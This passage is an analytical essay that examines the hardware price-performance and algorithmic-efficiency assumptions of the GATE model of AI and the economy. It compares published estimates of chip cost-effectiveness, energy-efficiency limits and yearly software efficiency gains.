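GATE bases its starting value for price-performance on one H100, which performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 3.15 × 10²² FLOP a year. The main text of *GATE* gives a price of about $30,000 and the appendix gives $40,000. These prices yield 1.05 × 10¹⁸ and 0.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/year per dollar, which the paper rounds to 10¹⁸. Users can set the value anywhere from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹.

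Most of that range is reachable without changing the chip very much, or at all:

| What one counts | H, in 10¹⁸ FLOP/year per dollar |
|---|---|
| H100 at $30,000, 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 1.0 |
| The same chip, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 0.07 |
| The same chip, 8-bit arithmetic | 2.1 |
| The same chip, 16-bit, running at 40% of peak speed | 0.4 |
| 16-bit H100-equivalent in a complete data centre, at $50,000 | 0.6 |
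| Average AI chip sold in early 2025, 16-bit equivalent | 1.9 |
| Nvidia GB300, late 2025, 16-bit equivalent | 2.8 |
| Google TPU v6e at Google's cost, 16-bit equivalent | 7.1 |

The three 16-bit equivalents come from Epoch AI's relative figures and its 2025 price of $26,000 for an H100. Bit-operations are divided by 16 to get operations, which somewhat overstates the performance of a chip that does best with very short numbers. GATE's starting value still looks about half as high as it should be for 2025. By the time the model came out, Blackwell chips already took the largest share of spending, so the average dollar no longer bought an H100.

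Epoch AI's prices for the TPU and the GB300 aren't comparable. Nvidia sells to outside customers, so its price includes its profit, whereas Google designs its own chips and pays manufacturing partners to make them. This difference explains part of the TPU's 2.5-to-1 advantage. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers it tracks spent roughly $53 billion on AI chip components in 2025, while total spending on the chips in its price-performance study was about $196 billion that year. Components therefore seem to account for little more than a quarter of what buyers pay, although the two figures don't cover quite the same companies. If so, stronger competition could raise H severalfold without any technical progress. GATE doesn't model this, because its H rises only through research.

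Prices can also go up. The Signal (2026), a newsletter, cites an August report by The Information that Nvidia's rack-sized systems were becoming about 17% more expensive, at around $8 million for 72 GPUs. Such an increase lowers H by 15% and cancels about five months of growth at 49% a year. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, so its growth rate doesn't reflect this increase.

Rental prices give another measure. A customer who pays p dollars an hour for a chip that performs F operations per second gets 3,600 × F / p operations per dollar. For chips with no release price, such as Google's, the 2023 study used rental prices and subtracted an assumed 40% profit margin for the cloud company. For chips with a release price, it spread the cost over an assumed life of two years. Assuming four years instead would double the operations per dollar for these chips but not change the figure for rented ones,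 so comparisons between the two groups depend heavily on these assumptions. Rents also change with demand. After they rose 30% in 2026, a dollar of rent bought 23% fewer operations from the same hardware.

Chips run below their peak speed in practice. The 2023 study cites a range of 20% to 70% of peak for AI training, depending on the model and how developers divide it among chips. Accounting for a constant fraction would lower H without changing its growth rate. But if memory continues to lag behind arithmetic, the fraction could fall, and actual price-performance would grow more slowly than the specifications imply. The level of H also matters in GATE, because the model calculates the stock of compute from peak speeds, while its initial training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is an estimate of operations actually performed. At 40% of peak, that run needs 2.5 times as many chips as GATE's value of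 H implies.

Benchmarks can measure actual performance directly. InferenceMAX, which Tom's Hardware describes, reports the total cost of ownership per million tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). This is much closer to what a buyer cares about than peak FLOP/s. But it would be awkward to use as H, because better software on the same chip also lowers the cost per token, and GATE would count that improvement in both H and S.

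Including the cost of the whole data centre lowers H further. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the Anthropic–Amazon data centre in New Carlisle at $35 billion for the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. That is nearly double the 2025 price of an H100. However, the building will outlast several generations of chips, so its full cost should not be assigned to the first.

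Growth rates are also lower for whole systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that performance per dollar rose by about a third a year, a continuous rate of roughly 28%, which is almost exactly GATE's 27.5%. GATE's rate is therefore too low for AI chips between 2023 and 2025 but about right for the systems that contain them. The comparison with whole systems seems more relevant, since training a large AI model requires networks and cooling as well as chips. But an assessment model that uses the growth rate for whole systems should not base its starting level on the price of a bare chip.

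### The ceiling on hardware efficiency

However cheap chips become, they still need electricity. The price of electricity and the energy that each operation requires therefore limit how many operations a dollar can buy. GATE takes the energy requirement from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all present processors. When a transistor switches or a wire changes voltage, the circuit charges or discharges, and almost all of the stored energy turns into heat. The energy per operation is therefore roughly

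(energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the amount of charge that a wire holds per volt. Ho and his co-authors estimated the best value that each quantity could plausibly reach. For example, a bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation, so they set the minimum at 30 switches. They allowed up to 3,000 because real chips also need control circuits. They used 0.1 to 0.6 volts for the voltage, compared with about 0.7 today. They then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

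That figure is for 4-bit arithmetic. The energy needed for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy, and the limit falls to 2.9 × 10¹⁴. An H100 achieves about 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that energy efficiency doubled every three years. At that rate, the improvement would take 23 years. The limit doesn't apply to technologies excluded from the estimate, including optical and analogue computing and reversible circuits, which recover some of the energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat.

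To get from operations per joule to H, *GATE* assumes that electricity becomes ten times cheaper, falling from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 × 10⁶ joules, so a dollar then buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules. The calculation continues:

(5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J) × (3.6 × 10⁸ J/$) = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/$

The paper rounds this to 10²⁴ and divides by an assumed hardware life of ten years, which gives a maximum H of 10²³ FLOP/year per dollar.

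As with the heat limit, this calculation uses the 4-bit figure, although GATE's starting value is for 16-bit arithmetic. With the paper's own 16-bit figure, the maximum is

(3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J) × (3.6 × 10⁸ J/$) / 10 years ≈ 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/year per dollar

Hardware can then improve 10,000-fold from GATE's starting value (13 doublings), compared with 100,000-fold (between 16 and 17 doublings) under the default.

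Reaching even the lower ceiling would require free chips, electricity 10 times cheaper, and the 207-fold improvement in energy efficiency. Ten years of electricity for an H100 costs about $6,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a fifth of the price of the chip, so H would rise 5-fold if buyers paid only for electricity. Multiplied together, the three factors would raise H about 10,000-fold. If electricity stays at 10 cents, the 16-bit ceiling is only about 10²¹, the bottom of the range available to GATE users.

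H would reach the higher, 4-bit ceiling if AI moved to 4-bit arithmetic, but only if a 4-bit operation contributed as much to an AI system as a 16-bit one. Any loss of quality would have to be counted as lower software efficiency. Ho and colleagues chose 4 bits partly because researchers had already proposed ways to train networks with 4-bit numbers. The size of the correction is also uncertain. An H100 performs only twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so chip performance has so far risen in inverse proportion to number length, not to its square. If that continued, the 16-bit ceiling would be about 4 × 10²².

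The ten-year life has the opposite effect. GATE's depreciation rate of 30% a year implies an average life of 3.3 years. A chip with a shorter life uses less electricity in total, so a buyer can run more chips at once on a given budget. With a life of 3.3 years, the 16-bit ceiling rises to about 3 × 10²². The starting value, H(0), also includes only the cost of the chip, while the ceiling includes only the cost of electricity. GATE has no separate electricity bill, so this difference matters little at first, when power is a small part of the total cost, but what H measures gradually changes during a simulation.

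The ceiling starts to matter long before hardware reaches it, because GATE slows growth throughout:

growth rate of H = g_H × (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H(0))

Here g_H is the growth rate that research would produce without a ceiling. The fraction is 1 at the start and falls by an equal amount with each tenfold improvement. With the default ceiling, each tenfold improvement removes 20% of the original growth rate, and with a ceiling of 10²² it removes 25%. If g_H stays at 27.5%, H grows as follows:

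| Years from the start | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10²³ | Ceiling of 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16-fold | 11.5-fold | 10.8-fold |
| 20 | 245-fold | 79-fold | 63-fold |
| 40 | 60,000-fold | 1,200-fold | 610-fold |

The choice of number format therefore makes little difference for the first decade or two. It matters sooner if AI brings a surge in research, the case GATE is meant to explore. If g_H were three times as high from the start, H would rise 6,400-fold in 20 years with the default ceiling and 2,200-fold with the 16-bit ceiling.

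## How gains in algorithmic efficiency are estimated

Researchers have to infer an algorithm's efficiency from the compute that different AI systems needed to reach the same performance, because it can't be looked up like a chip's speed and price. If an older system needed F₁ operations of training and a newer one needs F₂, software efficiency has risen by a factor of F₁ / F₂. Studies usually report how long it takes for the required compute to halve. A halving time of 12 months means efficiency grows by a factor of 2.0 per year, which is GATE's starting rate, and a halving time of 8 months means it grows by a factor of 2.8.

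It is hard to find two systems that perform equally well and whose compute is known, so researchers have tried four other ways to estimate efficiency gains. They retrain old and new designs to the same score, fit a scaling law with a time trend to published results, place models on a common scale of capability, or infer the gains from falling prices. The central estimates range from a 1.7-fold to an almost 60-fold gain per year.

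### Retraining models to a fixed score

The most direct method is an experiment. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used as their reference AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet. They trained later designs until each one matched that score. They then calculated the operations used in training by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it.

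EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass. Across the six designs that successively held the record, the number of operations needed halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of 1.7 per year. The study gives no confidence interval for this trend.

The result depends on details that seem minor. AlexNet took 90 passes to reach its final score but was almost there after 62, at 78.8%. If its designers had stopped at that point, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, and the halving time about 18 months. Hernandez and Brown also found that later designs reached AlexNet's score sooner when they smoothed the schedule that gradually reduces the size of training steps. This often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with no meaningful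 effect on the designs' final accuracy.

The choice of score can matter even more. A low score makes algorithms look unimportant, because an early design could have reached it with a bit more compute. Early designs might have been unable to reach a very high score with almost any amount of compute, so nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated halving times of 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% on ImageNet, 5.4 months for 84% and 20 days for 88%. They counted only a classifier's single best guess, so these percentages aren't comparable with AlexNet's 79.1%. But when Hernandez and Brown repeated their calculation with the score of ResNet-50, a stronger classifier from 2015, they got 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet.

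Hernandez and Brown believed that their method understates progress. It measures gains only after some system has reached the score, and that first system may be a larger advance than any that follows. They also found faster progress on other tasks. In machine translation, the Transformer of 2017 matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a yearly factor of about 4. They left out gains from shorter number formats and from keeping chips busier. Excluding the number formats is an advantage for an assessment model, since those gains already count towards H.

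Retraining ten-year-old language models at today's scale would be too expensive, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) trained old and new designs at small scale and extrapolated. It estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year, or 3,360-fold in total, with most of the gain depending on the scale of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from 2026, notes that the experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the estimate is for 10²³. The essay also puts the yearly factor slightly higher, at 2.23. Five orders of magnitude is a long way to extrapolate, but the experiment has a big advantage over the other methods for language models because the researchers chose what to vary.

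### Fitting a scaling law with a time trend

In the second method, researchers assume a formula in which performance depends on compute, data and the date, and fit it to published results for a large collection of models. The coefficient on the date measures progress in algorithms because it captures the improvement that compute and data don't explain.

Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classifiers, starting from a dataset of 124 models tested on ImageNet and using at most three from any one paper. In their formula, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data. The effective compute term is

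C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

One year of progress adds α_year to C, and doubling the compute adds α_compute × ln 2, so algorithmic progress halves the compute needed to reach a given C every ln 2 × α_compute / α_year years. The fitted values are 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year, which give a halving time of 0.67 years, or about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data and obtained a mean halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. At the mean, the compute requirement falls by a factor of 2.5 per year, and the interval corresponds to yearly factors from 1.4 to 10.

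This is nearly twice as fast as the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found on the same set of images. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that AlexNet's score was too easy a target, but this can't be the whole explanation, since their own halving time for an accuracy of 60% is under 8 months. They also suggest that the retrained models benefited from better software libraries. That seems doubtful, because a faster library shortens training without changing the number of operations. Erdil and Besiroglu's interval is wide, so the two studies may not disagree.

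For language models, the standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023, with scores on three collections of text (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank). They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the error that would remain however large both became. Ho and colleagues augmented this law with two time trends:

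L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better algorithms reduce each source of error. E is left out because the data were too noisy to estimate it, and including it made little difference to the halving time. Only A and B differ between the three collections of text.

The halving time follows from comparing the effect of a year with the effect of a larger model. A year of progress multiplies the first term by e^(−a). Using x times as many parameters multiplies it by x^(−α). The two effects are equal when x = e^(a / α), so progress acts as if the number of parameters were growing at a continuous rate of a / α, and the amount of data at b / β. With the fitted values, these rates are:

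parameters: 0.004 / 0.068 = 0.06 a year

data: 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90 a year

Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two rates, 0.96 a year. The halving time is then 0.693 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The study's own figure is 8.4 months, the median over resampled datasets, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The small difference comes from rounding and resampling. A halving time of 8.4 months is equivalent to a yearly factor of 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4, and later writers usually round it to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 and attributes it to a 2024 study. This looks like the same interval, so it probably shouldn't count as separate evidence.

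The fitted values suggest that nearly all the progress came from using data better, but this part of the result is unreliable. Neither a nor b differs significantly from zero on its own. In the resampled datasets, one tends to be high when the other is low, and only their combined effect is reasonably stable. The formula also can't show whether a gain came from an algorithm that learns more from the same text or from a better choice of text.

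A deeper problem is that compute budgets grew while algorithms improved. If newer models are nearly always larger, it is hard to tell from the data whether compute or algorithms made them better. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this. They also extrapolated their rate to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, and noted that nothing in their dataset shows a gain even half that large. Their robustness checks are fairly reassuring about the choice of formula, though. They tried around 90 specifications, and the ten that best predicted held-out data gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. They also looked directly for later models that matched three older ones with less compute, and found halving times of 5.9 months for GPT-2's level of performance, 6.9 for Gopher's and 14.9 for Megatron-LM's.

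All of these specifications assume that software quality depends only on the date, so that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given time. Epoch AI's essay, whose author worked on the study, reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. Dividing 0.96 by nine gives about 11% a year, which is slower than hardware. The essay calls the argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". It also recalculates the study's interval with updated data, giving a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year around the same central estimate of 3.

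### Comparing models on a common capability scale

Predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article is a poor test of a modern AI system, and harder tests don't stay useful for long. A typical benchmark (a standard set of test questions) goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved in a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, dealt with this by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and assumed that

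score = σ(s × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test are still comparable if other models link the tests they took. On this scale GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65.

To estimate efficiency, the researchers related capability to training compute, F:

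C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of a model's software. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average slope was 0.168. Given this slope, they could calculate b for every model with known compute, and among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 a year. Holding C constant, the compute requirement falls each year by a factor of

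e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This separates compute from algorithms more convincingly than a time trend does, but it relies heavily on a slope measured from only twelve models. Because k appears in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in k have large effects on the estimate. The slopes for the first two LLaMA generations give factors of 5 and 4 a year, while LLaMA 3.1's slope of 0.12 gives 20. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Including the uncertainty within each generation widens the range to between 1 and 50.

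Other ways of fitting the same data are also inconclusive. Estimating k from all models at once gives a factor of 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5). This is probably too low, because newer models had better algorithms as well as more compute, and the fit attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute. A regression on both compute and release date gives a factor of 20 (7 to 40), but it has the same problem because the two variables are correlated.

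The researchers also looked for individual models that matched an earlier capability with less compute. They divided the capability scale into overlapping windows 0.3 units wide, found the first model in each window and then followed the later models that set new records for low compute. Ten windows contained enough models to fit a line, and the fitted lines showed compute falling by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The study treats this as a sanity check and prefers its main estimate, which is reasonable because comparing individual models can produce implausible rates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around five times less compute. If that rate held for a year, compute would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

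*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a similar method and reaches a higher estimate. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of the index, it fits a line through the models that reached the level with less compute than any before them. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. A weighted mean of the slopes gives 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title, but the author chose the weights by judging how much to trust each level.

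The individual slopes in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* are even more scattered than those in the *Rosetta Stone* study. An index level of 45 gives a 30,000-fold reduction a year, while a level of 50 gives a 2-fold reduction, based on two models released five weeks apart. A commenter objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weak algorithms. The author reran the analysis without them and got 44-fold for the weighted mean and the same 16-fold for the median, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter's other points are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models for well-known benchmarks, and newer models often do more computation when answering a question, which replaces some training compute but isn't counted in the training total.

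Fitting a line through record-setting models also tends to overstate efficiency gains. Estimates of training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and a model is more likely to set a record for low compute if its compute has been underestimated. As more models come out, the lowest estimate tends to fall even if algorithms don't improve. Missing data can also make the line too steep. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much compute it used to train o1, which reached Grok 3's level of capability earlier and quite possibly with less compute. If o1 were included, the line would start lower and fall more slowly.

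### Working back from prices

The fourth method starts from what customers pay for a fixed level of performance. Prices are public even when a developer reveals nothing about its models, which makes the data much easier to get. The trouble is that a price reflects much more than algorithms. The yearly fall in price is roughly

hardware gain × software gain × fall in profit margins × gain in chip utilisation

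with each part expressed as a factor. To isolate the software gain, researchers have to divide by the other three.

An early contest shows how large those three can be. Hernandez and Brown describe DawnBench, in which participants tried to train an image classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy as cheaply as possible. The cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a 184-fold reduction. At the 17-month halving time they measured for the same accuracy, algorithms would cut the cost by a factor of about 1.6 in a year. Chips improving at GATE's rate would contribute another factor of 1.3. The remaining factor of more than 80 would come from cheaper cloud computing, better use of the chips and, presumably, an expensive first entry. Treating the whole fall in cost as algorithmic progress would therefore overstate that progress by two orders of magnitude.

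Suppose that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls tenfold in a year. If chips became 49% more cost-effective, as in Epoch AI's sales data, dividing by 1.49 leaves a 6.7-fold fall that hardware doesn't explain. If competition also cut the seller's profit from 60% to 20% of the price, that alone halved the price, and software accounts for the remaining factor of 3.4. If the seller instead rents its chips and rents rise by 30%, as they did in 2026, its software must have improved by a factor of 13 to cut the price tenfold at a constant margin.

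Profit margins are usually secret, so the best way to control for competition is to look only at open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Several companies sell access to the same open model, so none can charge much above cost for long. This removes most of the margin from the prices, but open models may not be typical.

Unlike the other three methods, prices for using a model reflect the compute needed to run it, and only indirectly the compute needed to train it. Developers can reduce the compute needed to run a model by training a smaller one for longer, which raises inference efficiency but lowers training efficiency. GATE uses the same S for both. Hernandez and Brown's limited data on running image classifiers support this simplification. The compute per image needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 15 months, and ResNet-50's every 13 months, compared with 16 and 17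 months for training compute.

### The estimates side by side

The table converts the estimates to yearly factors. It includes a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) that Epoch AI's essay lists. Most ranges are 95% intervals. The ranges for the two overall guesses are 80% intervals, and those for the direct check and MIRI's slopes are the lowest and highest values.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
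|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | Not given |
| Hernandez and Brown | Training translation models, 2014–2017 | 4 | Not given |
| Hernandez and Brown | Running image classifiers | 1.7–1.9 | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training image classifiers, from 2012 | 2.5 | 1.4–10 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4 (1.5–64 with updated data) |
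| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Language models, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1 | Not given |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Language models, mostly pre-training | 3 | 2–40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | Language models, mostly pre-training | 6 | 1–50 |
| The same, slope from all models | As above | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| The same, regression on compute and date | As above | 20 | 7–40 |
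| The same, direct check | Matching earlier capability | 10 | 2–400 |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2–30,000 |
| MIRI, weighted mean | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 57 | 2–30,000 |
| MIRI, overall guess | Catch-up over the next year | 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
| GATE's starting rate | All software | 2.0 | |

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything done afterwards to make the model more useful, such as training it to follow instructions or reason step by step. Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded post-training. There is no good estimate of its yearly contribution because developers publish little about it. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of 3-fold a year without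 explaining it, and Epoch AI's essay cites a roughly 10-fold gain from the first reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks. If pre-training contributes a 2.7-fold gain a year and post-training 3-fold, the combined gain is about 8-fold, close to the essay's overall guess of 10-fold.

The estimates also differ in whether they measure catch-up or progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat what an AI system has already done. Frontier progress is the gain that better algorithms bring to the largest and most capable models. Catch-up can be faster because followers can learn from the leader, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the larger BERT model with about 3% of its training compute.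 The compute that went into BERT doesn't appear in DistilBERT's total, so the saving looks like an improvement in algorithms. Distillation does save the follower compute, but it doesn't help anyone build a model better than BERT.

This distinction explains less than it may seem to. Hernandez and Brown also measured catch-up, in their case how little compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, and they found the lowest rate in the table. MIRI's estimate is higher partly because it covers a period in which distillation and reasoning models spread quickly. The direct check in the *Rosetta Stone* study measures almost the same thing as MIRI's analysis, using models from an overlapping period, and the two medians, 10 and 16, are much closer to each other than the slopes within either study are.

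Most of the remaining differences are probably noise. The *Rosetta Stone* study got central estimates from 2.7 to 20 from one dataset by changing the statistical method. Its main estimate of 6 is higher than the 2024 study's 2.7, but each lies within the other's interval, so the two studies give no good evidence that progress sped up after 2023 or that post-training explains the difference. A single comparison in Epoch AI's essay suggests a similar rate, a factor of 2 to 5 a year. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

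The studies agree that the compute required for language models falls severalfold a year, or at least halves. However, they share many weaknesses, and in some cases authors and compute estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of rows in the table suggests.

### Where GATE's rate falls

GATE starts software efficiency at a continuous growth rate of 70% a year, a yearly factor of 2.0, which means it doubles about every 12 months. Only Hernandez and Brown's results for image classifiers are lower. Epoch AI's documentation gives the doubling time for this rate as 16 months, the same figure Hernandez and Brown measured in 2020. Erdil and Besiroglu converted that figure to annual growth of 68.2%, which rounds to 70%. GATE's default may therefore come from image-classifier data ending in 2019, although the match could be a coincidence. If it does, the documentation and the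 equation disagree because GATE treats a yearly percentage as a continuous rate.

The published estimates may be too high for GATE. S has to measure progress on economically useful work in GATE, but developers improve fastest on the benchmarks they can easily measure. According to Epoch AI's essay, both Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson lowered the rates in their own forecasting models partly for this reason. The catch-up estimates are also the wrong ones for GATE's training compute, which determines what new tasks AI can do, because a developer at the frontier has no better model to distil.

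These arguments support a rate below the frontier estimates, but those estimates are about 2 to 6 before counting post-training. GATE has no separate variable for post-training, so S has to include it. A rate of 2.0 is plausible for pre-training alone and looks low for everything S is supposed to cover, though the evidence is too weak to rule it out.

The choice of growth rate matters because growth compounds. Over five years, algorithmic efficiency rises 33-fold at GATE's rate, about 140-fold if it grows by a factor of 2.7 a year, nearly 8,000-fold at a factor of 6 and 100,000-fold at a factor of 10. At that last rate, software would add an order of magnitude a year, about eight times as much as hardware adds at GATE's starting rate, and the details of chip prices would hardly affect the effective compute available in the first few years.

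## What a single measure of software leaves out

GATE's S multiplies compute by the same factor for training runs of every size, for every task and on every chip. The *GATE* paper illustrates S with programs that solve logic puzzles. If these programs have become 300 times more efficient since the 1990s, one operation today is worth 300 in the 1990s, but only for that kind of puzzle, whereas a growth model needs one number for all kinds of work.

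The fastest yearly estimates of software progress make a single efficiency multiplier hard to believe. Epoch AI's essay on software progress notes that the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make the newer one about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't look nearly that different, so either the estimates are wrong or they include something other than new algorithms.

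### Undoing improvements one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looked for the source of the gains with ablation experiments, which remove one component of a system to measure its contribution. The researchers started from a tiny (3.6-million-parameter) modern Transformer, the network design that has dominated language modelling since soon after its invention in 2017. They undid one improvement at a time, retrained the network and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

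Most improvements were small. The largest, a change in where the network rescales its internal signals, cut the compute requirement 1.87-fold. A better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) cut it 1.67-fold, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function 1.17-fold. The choice of schedule for shrinking the training steps made less than a 5% difference.

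Multiplying these factors overstates their combined effect. The researchers also built a "Retro Transformer" with four improvements undone. Multiplying the separate results gave an expected 3.55-fold reduction in compute from this version to the modern one, but the measured reduction was 1.33-fold. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network common in language models before 2017. The measured reduction was 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold from multiplication. The researchers attribute these gaps to the parts of a design depending on each other. Similarly, a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it in a modern car would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

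Published estimates suggest further gains from changes the study didn't test: 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3-fold from better data and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated in 2024.

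### Curves with different slopes

The ablations compared designs at a single, very low level of performance. To find out whether the gains grow with scale, the researchers trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best results of each type:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited compute. For the modern Transformer, A is 86.2 and α is 0.093. For the LSTM, A is 39.7 and α is 0.067. The Transformer's larger α means that its loss falls faster as compute grows. Let X be the compute with which an LSTM matches a Transformer trained with C. Then

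39.7 × X^(−0.067) = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

and solving for X gives

X / C ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.39

If both designs had the same α, the exponent on C would be zero and X / C would be a constant, as GATE's S requires. With these slopes, the Transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold every time compute grows tenfold:

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need, relative to the Transformer |
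|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 times |
| 10¹⁶ | 15 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 90 times |
| 10²⁰ | 540 times |
| 10²² | 3,200 times |

So no single number describes how much more efficient Transformers are. Only the top of the table is close to the experiments, which measured a 7.9-fold gap at one level of loss and a 29-fold gap at a lower one. The rest depends on both curves staying straight on a logarithmic plot.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute it takes as typical of 2023, the study attributes a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to early Transformers. Because the factors multiply, the study compares their logarithms, and by this measure the move accounts for 72% of the total 3,360-fold gain. Another 3.7-fold comes from a correction in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Influential advice from 2020 was to put most of any extra compute into larger models, but a 2022 study found that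 the amount of data should grow about as fast as the number of parameters. Using the wrong mix loses more efficiency at larger scales. The two changes together make up 88% of the logarithmic gain, though the researchers acknowledge that many developers may not have followed the 2020 advice. All the other improvements together contribute a factor of 2.6.

These extrapolated figures are very sensitive to the fitted slopes. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, with the curves still passing through the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The study treats the improvements made to Transformers after 2017 as a constant factor because the fitted slopes of the old and modern versions are so close (0.089 and 0.093). Taken at face value, even that difference would roughly double the modern version's advantage by 10²² FLOP.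 Little research exists on how best to train large LSTMs, and better settings might have given them a steeper slope. The experiments are decent evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least over the range they cover, but they provide little information about its exact size in a frontier model.

### When more compute looks like better algorithms

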